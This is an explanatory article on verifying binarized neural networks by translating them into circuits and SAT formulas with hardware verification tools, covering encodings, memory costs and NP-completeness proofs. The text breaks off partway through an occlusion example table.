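# Verifying binarized neural networks with hardware verification tools, and how hard it is to share computations between neurons

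## What is a binarized neural network, and what does it mean to verify one?

A binarized neural network (BNN) is a neural network in which every weight and every neuron output is either +1 or −1. Ordinary networks store these quantities as 16-bit or 32-bit numbers and spend most of their running time multiplying and adding them. With only two values, multiplying reduces to comparing two bits, and adding reduces to counting, so BNNs need little memory and computation. They are also essentially digital circuits, and chip designers already have good tools for proving that a circuit never does something it shouldn't.

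Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, showed how to train such networks to nearly the accuracy of ordinary ones on small image datasets. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, translated trained BNNs into circuits and checked them with hardware tools. Direct translation failed on networks with thousands of inputs and neurons, so they looked for neurons whose weights partly matched and reused the counting those neurons had in common, although choosing what to share is itself a hard problem.

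### One neuron in two notations

The layers of a BNN run from layer 0, the input, to layer L, the output, with the hidden layers in between. A neuron multiplies each value from the layer before it by a weight and adds up the products. One of those values is a constant +1, the bias, whose weight shifts the sum up or down by one regardless of the input. The sign activation then sets the neuron's output to +1 if the sum is zero or more and to −1 if it is negative. Cheng and colleagues leave out the sign activation in the output layer, so each output neuron gives a whole number, the score of one class, such as a digit or a kind of traffic sign. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. Verification concerns the network after training has fixed the weights.

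Cheng and colleagues' example neuron has a bias and four other inputs. Here it is worked through in ±1 form and then in 0/1 form.

| | Bias | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (±1) | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | |
| Weight (±1) | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | |
| Product | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | sum = 1, output +1 |
| Value (0/1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
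| Weight (0/1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| XNOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | count = 3, output 1 |

The upper half applies the definition directly. The products add up to 1, which is not negative, so the neuron outputs +1. The lower half uses 1 for +1 and 0 for −1. The product of two ±1 values is +1 exactly when the values are equal, so the multiplication becomes an XNOR, the logic gate that outputs 1 when its two input bits match. The neuron outputs 1 if the number of matches is at least half the number of inputs, rounded up. Here three of the five pairs match, which meets the threshold of 3, so the neuron outputs 1.

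The two forms always give the same answer. Suppose a neuron has m inputs, bias included, and c of them match their weights. Each match adds 1 to the weighted sum and each mismatch subtracts 1, so the sum is c − (m − c) = 2c − m. This is zero or more exactly when c is at least m/2. In the example, c is 3 and m is 5, so the sum is 2·3 − 5 = 1.

The networks people train are a little more complicated. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual building block, in which the weighted sum y can include a real-valued bias and passes through batch normalization before the sign. Batch normalization rescales y to z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ, using four real numbers that training fixes for each neuron. If α is positive, z is zero or more exactly when y ≥ μ − σγ/α, which is a constant. The neuron therefore still compares a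 count with a fixed whole number, but that number need not be half the number of inputs. If α is negative, the comparison becomes "at most". Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) accordingly define a BNN neuron in the general form, as a bit that is true exactly when at least k of its n inputs match their weights.

### Why people build them

The main appeal of binarized networks is that they save memory. A one-bit weight takes a thirty-second of the space of a 32-bit one, and Courbariaux and colleagues point out that memory traffic shrinks by the same factor. This matters more than the simpler arithmetic. By the figures they cite for an older generation of chips, one 32-bit floating-point multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules, while fetching 64 bits from main memory uses 1,300 to 2,600. The arithmetic also needs less hardware. On an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can rewire, a 32-bit floating-point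 multiplier takes up about 200 logic slices and an XNOR gate takes one.

Binarizing a network reduces its accuracy, though by less than it used to. On ImageNet, the standard large test of image recognition, the original 2016 method gets 42.2% of images right with the ResNet-18 network, against 69.6% for the same network with real-valued weights. In *SURGE* (2026), a newer training method brings the binarized version to 66.7%. On the easier CIFAR-10 images, it reaches 93.1%, against 94.8% for the real-valued version. Some of the remaining gap comes from the sign function, which maps a sum of 1 and a sum of 500 to the same output. In *Beyond a Single Sign*, Gupta, Yayla and Kumar (2026) compared each sum with two thresholds instead of one and passed both results on, which raised a binary vision model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.6% to 75.8%.

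Anyone hoping to verify these networks should read such scores with care, because the most accurate "binary" networks are usually not binary throughout. Harary, Sharoni and colleagues (2026) note in *PiC-BNN* that designers typically keep batch normalization, the output layer and sometimes the first layer in full precision. The savings also fall short of the theoretical maximum, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) put at 64-fold in *BD-Net*. ReActNet, a well-known binary design, cut the operations of its full-precision model only 6.5-fold, from 569 million to 87 million.

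Harary and colleagues built a chip that runs a small, purely binary network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. It classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 95.2% accuracy, at 560,000 images a second, on 0.8 milliwatts. The methods of Cheng and colleagues work on networks of about this size, though the number of layers may differ by a few. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) introduced a much larger model, a language model with 27 billion weights of ±1 that fits on a phone. However, it is not a BNN in the sense used here, because it multiplies groups of those weights by 16-bit scaling factors, so its sums are not counts.

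### The verification problem

Cheng and colleagues state the problem as deciding whether a specified unwanted relation between a BNN's input and output holds for at least one input. A verifier should either produce such an input as a counterexample or prove that none exists, which means the network is safe with respect to that relation.

The user chooses what counts as unwanted. The most common choice is a failure of robustness, where a small change to an image changes its label. Narodytska and colleagues call a network robust at an image if no change up to a chosen size leads to a wrong label, where the size might be the largest change to any one pixel. When the inputs are bits, the natural measure is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ, which Yang and colleagues use. The unwanted relation is then that the input differs from the original image in at most ε bits and the output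 differs from the original image's output. A proof of robustness covers only one image and its neighbors, so people usually verify a batch of images.

Cheng and colleagues chose a different kind of property, one that covers every possible input. Their example is whether any image can make the network classify it as both a priority road sign and a stop sign with high confidence. Since the scores of a BNN are counts, they can write this as a pair of inequalities. With 100 neurons in the last hidden layer, "60% confident in both classes" becomes "both scores are at least 60". The property is stronger because it isn't tied to a reference image, but the counterexample may be noise that no camera would ever record. The verifier cannot determine whether a carmaker should worry about such an image.

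Testing can find a counterexample to either property but cannot rule one out. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and if each is a single bit there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, roughly 10²³⁶. At 560,000 images a second, the chip above would need about 10²³⁰ seconds to try them all. Checking robustness at a single image involves far fewer cases, but their number grows quickly with the number of pixels flipped. There are 2.4 trillion ways to flip exactly five of the 784 pixels, and testing them all would take the chip 50 days.

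A verifier is sound if, whenever it reports that a property holds, no counterexample exists. It is complete if it can prove every property that does hold, given enough time and memory. The appendix of *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes a typical method that is sound but not complete. The verifier computes a range that is certain to contain the network's true outputs, and if nothing in that range violates the property, the property holds. If the range is too wide, the verifier returns "don't know". An exact translation into logic avoids this problem, but a complete verifier can still run out of time, which in practice also leaves the question undecided.

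A verifier based on a sound algorithm can still give wrong answers because, as *SoundnessBench* (2024) stresses, its implementation can have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check from outside. The field's annual contest penalizes wrong answers heavily. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, running out of time earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

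Verifiers for ordinary networks often reason about exact real numbers, while the networks themselves run on rounded ones. A counterexample very near the boundary may therefore violate the property in one piece of software and satisfy it in another. Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise that uses a fixed reference program and a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the outputs, but they concede that it does not remove the difficulty. The difficulty mostly disappears in a purely binary network, because counting bits involves no rounding. Rounding errors can occur only when each neuron's threshold is calculated, which happens once.

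### SAT, and what "hard" means

The methods of Cheng and colleagues and of Narodytska and colleagues both end with a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which is to decide whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true/false values to its variables makes it true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. Programs that decide this, called SAT solvers, normally take the formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of variables or negated variables.

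A small neuron makes a good example. Give it three inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, all with weight +1, and an output y that is true exactly when at least two inputs are true. Six clauses capture it:

- (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ y), (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ y), (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ y): any two true inputs make y true.
- (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬y), (x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬y), (x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬y): any two false inputs make y false.

A weight of −1 negates the variable. Verifying a network means writing clauses for all its neurons, adding clauses that describe the unwanted behavior, and giving them all to a solver. If the clauses are satisfiable, the network can misbehave, and the values of the input variables are the counterexample. If they are unsatisfiable, the network cannot misbehave in this way. Spelling out every combination, as above, would take about 10²³⁵ clauses for one neuron with 784 inputs and a bias, so Cheng and colleagues first build a counting circuit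 and derive the clauses from that.

Complexity theory addresses how long the solver might take. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, which is the usual rough standard for "feasible". NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment serves as the certificate. BNN verification is also in NP, provided the unwanted relation can be checked in polynomial time. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) gives the short argument for a network with two output classes, which is to guess an input and then run the network on it. Here, a "yes" means that a counterexample exists. A "no" has no similarly convenient certificate, and a proof of it can be enormous.

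A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-hard problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Some NP-hard problems are not yes/no questions, such as finding the best way for neurons to share their counting. A problem that is both NP-hard and in NP is NP-complete. SAT is NP-complete, and Cheng and colleagues prove that BNN verification is too. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case. SAT solvers routinely solve very large formulas from real chips, and only experiments can show whether formulas from neural networks are as easy to solve.

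## How does a hardware verification tool check a binarized network?

Before manufacturing a circuit, chip designers usually have synthesis software rewrite it to use fewer gates or run faster. A bug in that software could change what the circuit computes, so designers run an equivalence check to prove that the old and new versions give the same outputs for every input. Equivalence checking is one of the main uses of the tools that Cheng and colleagues adopted, and it needs only a small change to check a BNN.

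In its basic form, an equivalence check applies to combinational circuits, whose outputs depend only on their current inputs. *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking* (Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2006) describes the usual method, which joins the two circuits into a single circuit called a miter. Both circuits receive the same inputs. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, compares each pair of corresponding outputs, and an OR gate combines the results into one bit. That bit is 1 exactly when the circuits disagree. The tool then uses a SAT solver to search for an input that makes the bit 1. If no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver returns an input on which they differ.

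YosysHQ's *Symbolic model checking*, a page from the manual of the open-source synthesis program Yosys, gives a small example with two circuits that add 32-bit numbers, one directly and the other in two 16-bit halves. There are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, but the miter comparing them becomes a formula of 945 variables and 2,505 clauses, and the solver proves that the circuits are equivalent.

A BNN usually has no second circuit to compare it with. *ABC* (Brayton and Mishchenko, 2010) describes a miter for this case. The designer adds logic to a single circuit, and this logic outputs 1 if the circuit violates a given property. As before, the tool requires the output to be 1, and the solver either finds a violation or proves that there isn't one.

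### The six steps

Cheng and colleagues' procedure runs as follows:

1. Turn each neuron into a small circuit, a neuron module. All the modules have the same structure and differ only in their weights and biases.
2. Wire the modules together in the shape of the network.
3. Build a property module. It takes all the network's inputs and outputs and produces one bit, which is 1 when the unwanted relation holds.
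4. Connect the property module to the network. The combined circuit is the miter.
5. Translate the miter into CNF.
6. Run a SAT solver on the CNF.

The property module is often small. For the question of whether any image scores at least 60 in two classes at once, the module needs two comparators and an AND gate. A robustness question takes more logic because the module must count the input bits that differ from the reference image, compare that count with ε, and check whether the predicted class has changed.

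Cheng and colleagues wrote a program that reads a trained network from Intel's Neon framework and writes the miter in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. The program then calls Yosys, which replaces operations in the Verilog such as "add" and "compare" with logic gates. Next it calls ABC, which stores the gates in a compact form, simplifies them and converts them to CNF, a list of clauses. The SAT solver Cryptominisat5 receives only this list.

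Yosys can also do part of the assembly itself. YosysHQ's *miter* documents a command that takes a design containing an assertion and replaces its ordinary outputs with a single output that goes to 1 when the assertion fails.

### From weights to gates

A neuron module compares inputs with weights, counts the matches and tests the count against a threshold. The comparison needs almost no logic, because training has already fixed the weights. Each XNOR gate can be replaced by a wire if its weight is 1, since it outputs its input unchanged, or by an inverter if its weight is 0, since it outputs the opposite. The bias is a constant with a fixed weight, so it adds a known 0 or 1 to the count, and the designer can account for it by adjusting the threshold.

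Most of the circuit counts 1s. Its basic part is the full adder, which takes three bits and outputs the number of 1s as a two-digit binary number. The lower digit is the sum bit and the upper digit is the carry bit. A half adder does the same for two bits.

*Translating Pseudo-Boolean Constraints into SAT* (Eén and Sörensson, 2006) gives a simple way to arrange the adders. All the bits start in a pile of ones. A full adder takes three bits from the pile, returns the sum bit to it and puts the carry bit in a new pile of twos. This repeats until one or two bits remain. If two remain, a half adder combines them in the same way. The last bit in the pile is the lowest digit of the count. The same procedure is then applied to the twos, the fours and so on.

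Each full adder replaces three bits with two, so the number of bits falls by one each time. Counting n bits therefore takes slightly fewer than n full adders. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the procedure uses 774 full adders and 7 half adders and produces a ten-digit binary count. Cheng and colleagues do not describe how they arranged their adders, but a balanced tree of ordinary binary adders is about the same size.

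The threshold test needs few gates, at most nine for a ten-digit count, because the threshold is a constant. The circuit goes through the digits of the count from lowest to highest, keeping one bit that records whether the digits so far reach the corresponding part of the threshold. An AND gate combines that bit with the next digit of the count if the threshold has a 1 in that position, and an OR gate does so if it has a 0.

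### And-inverter graphs

ABC stores every circuit as an and-inverter graph (AIG), a network of two-input AND gates in which any wire can be marked as negated. AND and negation are enough to build every other gate. For example, a ∨ b is ¬(¬a ∧ ¬b), which takes one AND gate. The XOR of a and b is ¬(a ∧ b) ∧ ¬(¬a ∧ ¬b), which takes three.

With only one kind of gate, duplicates are easy to find. Before ABC creates an AND gate, it looks up the two inputs in a table and reuses any existing gate with the same inputs. Brayton and Mishchenko call this structural hashing. In a half adder, the sum bit is a XOR b and the carry bit is a ∧ b, which would take four AND gates if built separately. But the XOR already contains a ∧ b, so three are enough. A full adder consists of two half adders and an OR gate, so it needs seven AND gates instead of nine.

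Structural hashing also merges some gates across neurons. Three inputs can have only eight combinations of weights, so a layer of 100 neurons that all feed the same three inputs to an adder needs at most eight different versions of that adder. On an MNIST-sized first layer, built as described above, this removes nearly a third of the full adders. The benefit shrinks quickly later in the count, because nine inputs already have 512 combinations of weights. It also disappears if the neurons group their inputs differently. Two neurons that agree on 300 weights may still have few identical gates if those weights are scattered among others on which they disagree. Sharing the count over all 300 requires choosing the grouping deliberately, as Cheng and colleagues' factoring does.

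Equivalence checkers also use a stronger method that merges gates that compute the same function but are built differently. Mishchenko and colleagues feed random inputs to the miter and note which gates agree on all of them. A SAT solver then tests each candidate pair, and the tool merges those proved equal. They also rewrite the circuit between solving attempts, and a single quick pass of rewriting solved one industrial problem that had remained unsolved after hours of computation.

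It is unclear how much of this would carry over to BNNs. Two versions of the same chip tend to have many matching internal points, but a miter for a single network has no second version to match. Cheng and colleagues ran none of ABC's further optimization commands before generating clauses, so their experiments don't test this.

### From gates to clauses

One could expand the whole circuit into a single formula over the input variables and rearrange it into CNF, but the result can be exponentially larger than the circuit. Tseitin's translation avoids this by giving the output of every gate a variable of its own. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c, three clauses make c equal to a ∧ b:

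- (¬c ∨ a) and (¬c ∨ b): if the output is true, both inputs are true.
- (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c): if both inputs are true, the output is true.

Inverters need no clauses because they can be written as negated variables. A last clause, containing only the variable for the miter's output, requires that output to be 1. The number of clauses is therefore about three times the number of AND gates. Mishchenko and colleagues use a more compact conversion that detects larger gates, such as XORs, and translates each as a unit. Similarly, Eén and Sörensson translate a full adder into 14 clauses, 8 for the sum bit and 6 for the carry, instead of the 21 that seven separate AND gates would need.

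Unit propagation is the rule that if all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. A modern solver applies this rule to these clauses until nothing new follows, then chooses a value for another variable and continues. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it, adds a clause that rules out that combination, and backtracks.

This scheme works poorly on XOR gates, because the solver can't conclude anything until it knows all but one of the values around the gate. Eén and Sörensson note that SAT solvers tend to perform poorly on formulas with many XORs, and adders contain many of them. CryptoMiniSat was a sensible choice in this respect. Soos's *CryptoMiniSat 2.5.0* describes how an early version finds the XORs hidden in a formula and handles them separately. Newer versions can also solve groups of XORs together as linear equations,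 using Gauss-Jordan elimination. According to CryptoMiniSat's documentation, this has been part of the default build only since version 5.8, which appeared after Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A current version might do better on their formulas, or it might turn elimination off, as it does when elimination isn't helping.

### One neuron from weights to counterexample

The example neuron from the previous section has weights 1, 0, 0, 1 for its four inputs, a bias weight of 0 and a threshold of 3. The constant bias input is 1, so it never matches its weight and adds nothing to the count. The second and third inputs pass through inverters. The neuron therefore outputs 1 when at least three of x₁, ¬x₂, ¬x₃ and x₄ are true.

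Now suppose that the neuron should never output 1 when x₄ is 0. The property module is a single AND gate that computes y ∧ ¬x₄, where y is the neuron's output. The whole miter then looks like this:

| Part | Takes in | Produces | AND gates | Clauses, 3 per AND gate | Clauses, larger gates as units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adder | x₁, ¬x₂, ¬x₃ | sum s, carry c | 7 | 21 | 14 |
| Half adder | s, x₄ | ones digit n₀, carry d | 3 | 9 | 7 |
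| Half adder | c, d | twos digit n₁, fours digit n₂ | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Comparator | n₀, n₁, n₂ | y = n₂ ∨ (n₁ ∧ n₀) | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Property module | y, x₄ | m = y ∧ ¬x₄ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Requirement that m is 1 | m | | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 | 49 | 38 |

The solver starts from m = 1, which forces y to be 1 and x₄ to be 0. Since x₄ is 0, there can be at least three matches only if x₁, ¬x₂ and ¬x₃ are all true. With these three inputs true, the full adder gives s = 1 and c = 1. The first half adder then gives n₀ = 1 and d = 0, and the second gives n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 0. The count is binary 011, or 3, so y is 1 as required.

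The solver returns values for all the variables, but only the input values matter. Here they are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = x₃ = x₄ = 0, or +1, −1, −1, −1 in the other notation. Running the original neuron on these inputs gives −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is not negative, so the neuron does output +1 and the counterexample is real. The procedure is the same for an MNIST network, but the input variables are 784 pixels, which the user can view as a square image.

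The answer is the opposite under a stricter condition, where the unwanted behavior is an output of 1 when both x₁ and x₄ are 0. Because x₄ is 0, the carry d and n₂ are also 0. The output can then be 1 only if n₀ and n₁ are both 1, which requires s and c to be 1. But when x₁ is 0, the full adder's carry c can be 1 only if ¬x₂ and ¬x₃ are both 1, and then the sum bit s is 0. This contradicts the requirement that s be 1. The solver reached the contradiction without guessing, so it has proved that the behavior is impossible.

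Such a proof is about the clauses, which describe the network only if every program run before the solver worked correctly. A mistake in the Verilog or in the conversion to CNF could make a dangerous network look safe.

Adders are wasteful for a neuron this small. Listing the combinations directly, as in the previous section's three-input example, takes 10 clauses for "at least three of four", while the adders and comparator take 34. But the direct list grows very quickly as inputs are added. With seven inputs and a threshold of four, it takes 70 clauses, while adders take 56. With 784 inputs, the direct list is too long to use, while the adders and comparator take about 11,000 clauses, which a solver can handle easily.

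### Sorting instead of adding

A circuit can also test a threshold without producing a binary count, by using a sorting network. This takes a list of bits and outputs the same bits with all the 1s first. At least k inputs are 1 exactly when the k-th output is 1, so that output is the answer and the circuit needs no comparator at the end. The network is built from two-bit sorters, each of which uses an OR gate for the larger bit and an AND gate for the smaller one, with no XOR gates.

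For the small neuron above, a sorting network needs 7 gates and 21 clauses once gates that do not affect the third output are removed, which is fewer than the adders need. For large neurons, sorting needs more clauses than adding, because the number of two-bit sorters in the standard design grows in proportion to n log² n, while the number of adders grows in proportion to n. For 1,024 inputs, sorting takes about 144,000 clauses and adding takes about 14,000.

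Eén and Sörensson argue that the extra clauses can be worthwhile because they let the solver deduce more. For example, if a formula requires at least four of six variables to be true and two are already false, the other four must be true. With a sorting network, unit propagation always finds this. With adders, unit propagation can miss this, and the solver then has to guess. In their tests on 39 problems, the solver solved 37 within 1,000 seconds using only sorting networks and 23 using only adders.

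Cheng and colleagues tried sorting networks on BNNs and found no computational benefit. They call this an initial evaluation and give no figures, so it is weak evidence, but there are plausible reasons for the difference. A BNN contains thousands of neurons with hundreds or thousands of inputs each, so a tenfold increase in clauses is a bigger problem than it would be with a few short constraints. Also, Eén and Sörensson's guarantee applies to constraints that have to hold. A hidden neuron's output is usually not fixed in advance, and until it is, the solver can't reason backward from it to the neuron's inputs.

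It is still unclear whether sorting or adders work better in general. Karpiński and Piotrów (2019), in *Competitive Sorter-based Encoding of PB-Constraints into SAT*, defended sorting when research had come to favor a third approach, based on decision diagrams. Other tests have found that well-optimized adders do surprisingly well. Settling the question for BNNs would require comparing the methods on the same trained networks and reporting the sizes and times.

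### Why the direct translation ran out of memory

Every connection between two neurons adds roughly one full adder to the circuit. A layer with n inputs and m neurons therefore has about n × m full adders, or 7 × n × m AND gates.

Applying this rule to the three networks that Cheng and colleagues tested gives the following estimates. They are based on three clauses per AND gate and do not account for merging across neurons. They include only the two output neurons that appear in the property, since the others cannot affect the answer. The traffic sign images have three bits per pixel.

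| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Connections | AND gates | Clauses | Direct translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 784 | 3 × 100 | 0.1 million | 0.7 million | 2 million | fits in memory |
| Traffic 2 | 2,352 | 3 × 500 | 1.7 million | 12 million | 35 million | fits in memory |
| Traffic 3 | 2,352 | 3 × 1,000 | 4.4 million | 30 million | 91 million | runs out of memory |

Cheng and colleagues ran Cryptominisat with 16 threads on a machine with 250 GB of memory. At 50 bytes each, including the solver's indexes, the formula's 91 million short clauses would take up less than 5 GB, but each thread keeps its own copy, which brings the total to more than 70 GB. The solver also stores data for 30 million variables and the clauses it learns as it works, which can be long and number in the millions on a hard problem. Together, these probably filled the memory, although the paper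 does not give a breakdown.

If so, running fewer threads might have let the largest network fit, though the search would have been slower. Cheng and colleagues also suggest generating the clauses directly, without Yosys, to avoid repeated work in the conversion. Neither change would alter how the circuit grows. Counting once for several neurons does reduce the number of full adders, and *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) removes the adders altogether by building neurons into the solver as a native type of constraint.

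### Networks made of gates from the start

Some recent work avoids most of the counting by training logic gate networks instead. Each node in such a network is a two-input gate, such as AND or XOR, and training selects which of the 16 possible gates it should be. Gates have no gradients, so during training each node is a weighted mixture of smooth functions that stand in for the gates. For instance, an AND of two values becomes their product (*Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, 2026). After training, each node keeps only the gate with the highest weight, and the network is an ordinary circuit.

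In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) check logic gate networks with a SAT solver. They translate each gate directly into a few clauses. Only the last step requires counting, because each class has a block of output bits and the predicted class is the one with the most 1s. They use sorting networks for this count.

Checking robustness or fairness involves two inputs at once, which makes it similar to the original equivalence check. The formula contains two copies of the same network. It requires the inputs to be similar, the first copy to predict a class with high confidence, and the second copy to predict a different class. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no small change to the input can alter a confident prediction anywhere in the input space. For fairness, the two inputs describe people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such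 as gender or ethnicity.

Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five datasets of personal records, covering subjects such as income, credit and criminal justice. For each network, they searched for the lowest confidence level at which the fairness property holds. Nearly all the searches finished within the eight-hour limit. The exceptions were networks with more than 100 gates per layer trained on the German Credit data, which has the most features.

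The largest of these circuits has only about 900 gates, whereas a single BNN neuron that reads an MNIST image takes more than 5,000 AND gates. Kresse and colleagues leave complex image classification to future work, so their results do not show that logic gate networks would be easier to verify than BNNs on the same task.

One experiment by Kresse and colleagues bears on how much counting adds to solving time. On the Adult income data, solving time rose only a little when they held the output layer at 150 gates and enlarged the earlier layers, but it rose substantially when they enlarged the output layer instead. A larger output layer means more bits to count, but it also allows finer differences in confidence, which they consider important, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Accuracy was higher with the largest output layer (83.4%) than when only the earlier layers grew (82.6%).

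## How hard is the verification problem itself?

The hardware procedure turns a question about a network into a SAT formula. SAT is NP-complete, but that doesn't show the original question is hard, because people can also write easy problems as SAT formulas. A hardness proof must instead turn any SAT formula into a network, so that verifying the network determines whether the formula is satisfiable. Cheng and colleagues do this with a network of only one layer.

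Membership in NP is easier to show than NP-hardness, since checking a counterexample takes only one run of the network. For an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each and ten outputs, the counterexample is 784 bits long and the run compares about 99,000 pairs of bits.

### One neuron per clause

The reduction starts from 3SAT, an NP-complete version of SAT in which every clause has three literals. For a formula with m variables, the network has one input per variable, set to +1 for true and −1 for false, and an extra input xₘ₊₁. Each clause has one neuron, connected to the clause's three variables and the extra input. A variable has weight −1 if it appears plainly in the clause and +1 if it appears negated. The extra input's weight and the bias are both −1.

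Cheng and colleagues' example has six variables, so the extra input is x₇. The clause (x₃ ∨ ¬x₅ ∨ x₆) becomes a neuron with the weighted sum −x₃ + x₅ − x₆ − x₇ − 1. With x₇ set to +1, there are eight cases:

| x₃ | x₅ | x₆ | True literals | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | false | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| true | true | false | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| false | false | false | 1 | −1 | −1 |
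| false | true | true | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| true | false | false | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| true | true | true | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| false | false | true | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| true | false | true | 3 | −5 | −1 |

Each true literal adds −1 to the sum and each false one adds +1, so with t true literals the sum is (3 − t) − t − 2 = 1 − 2t. The neuron outputs −1 exactly when the clause is true. Let the unwanted behavior be that x₇ is +1 and every neuron outputs −1. Some input causes this exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast verifier would also solve 3SAT quickly.

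The extra input serves as a second bias. Without it, the sum would be 2 − 2t, and a clause with one true literal would give 0, which the sign activation maps to +1. The property must fix the extra input at +1, but the published proof mistakenly states it as an implication that if the extra input is +1, then all neurons output −1. Any input with −1 in that position satisfies the implication automatically, so every formula would appear satisfiable. Replacing "if … then" with "and" repairs the proof.

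Reversing the signs would have avoided the extra input. The sum x₃ − x₅ + x₆ + 1 equals 2t − 2, which is zero or more exactly when the clause is true. The property then requires every neuron to output +1.

The clause neurons read only a few inputs each, whereas many trained BNNs connect every neuron to every input. Full connection doesn't make the problem easier, because the construction can give each variable two inputs and have the property require them to be equal. A neuron then cancels a variable it doesn't need by giving the two copies opposite weights. If the property also fixes two spare inputs at +1, the sum for a clause becomes 4t − 3, which again is negative only when t is 0.

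### Moving the AND into the network

One layer is enough because each neuron checks its own clause, and the property requires all the clauses to be true at once.

A one-layer network is easy to verify against a simpler property. To find out whether a single neuron can output +1, it is enough to test the input that matches all its weights. It is even easy to check whether two classes can both score at least 60. If the two output neurons have equal weights on a inputs and different weights on d inputs, matching the a inputs and splitting the others evenly gives both neurons a score of at least a + d/2, rounded down, and no input can give both more. Cheng and colleagues' proof therefore doesn't show that simple properties are hard to check, even for deeper networks.

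Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, prove that they are. They take a network with two classes, +1 and −1, and ask only whether any input gives +1. Their construction builds the whole formula out of neurons:

- An OR neuron adds three literals and a bias of 2. With t true literals the sum is 2t − 1, which is negative only when t is 0.
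- An AND neuron adds the outputs of n clause neurons and a bias of −(n − 1). If s clauses are true, the sum is 2(s − n) + 1. This is 1 when all the clauses are true and −1 or less otherwise.
- A weight of −1 negates a variable.

The final neuron outputs +1 exactly when the input satisfies the formula, so even deciding whether a network can give a particular answer is NP-complete.

Cheng and colleagues' definition restricts the bias weight to +1 or −1, which rules out biases of 2 and −(n − 1). Networks with batch normalization have such thresholds, but the result also holds under the strict definition. An OR neuron works with a bias of 1, as in the reversed version above. The AND neuron needs additional hidden neurons that always output +1. A neuron that adds x₁ and a bias of 1 does this, since its sum is 0 or 2. The AND neuron reads n − 2 of these with weight −1, and its own bias of −1 brings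 the total to −(n − 1).

### Covering part of an image

Goyal and Dutta also consider occlusion, in which a rectangular patch hides part of an image. They ask whether a patch of a given size, in any position, can change the network's answer. How hard this is to decide depends on what the patch may contain.

If every pixel in the patch can take any value from 0 to 255 independently, the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because the patch's position and contents serve as a certificate. To prove hardness, Goyal and Dutta let the patch cover the entire image and use one pixel per variable. A first layer outputs +1 for pixels above 127.5 and −1 for pixels below it, and the rest of the network evaluates the formula as before. They can assume that the network assigns −1 to the original image, because otherwise that image would already encode a satisfying assignment. A patch then changes the network's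 output exactly when its pixels encode a satisfying assignment.

The argument uses a patch as large as the image, but it also works when the patch is an arbitrarily small fraction of the image, because one can surround the original image with pixels that the network ignores. The hardness depends on how many pixels can vary freely. The same argument covers robustness measured in Hamming distance when ε, the number of bits that may change, is part of the input. For a fixed ε, the number of images to try is polynomial in the number of pixels, so the problem is formally easy, but trying them all is already slow at ε = 5.

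The problem becomes much easier if the whole patch must have one color, c. For a fixed patch position, the sum at each neuron in the first hidden layer is a constant from the pixels outside the patch plus c times the total weight of the pixels inside it. This sum is a straight-line function of c, so it crosses zero at most once. Goyal and Dutta call this crossing a breakpoint. A first hidden layer with N neurons has at most N breakpoints, and between two neighboring breakpoints none of the layer's outputs change. Later layers depend only on those outputs, so their outputs can't change either.

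Their example has an image of six pixels, with a patch over the last four. The two first-layer neurons have sums 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, so the breakpoints are −1 and −1.5. Running the remaining layers with the weights they give produces these predictions:

| Color c | First neuron | Second neuron | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −1.5 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| from −1.5 to just below −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
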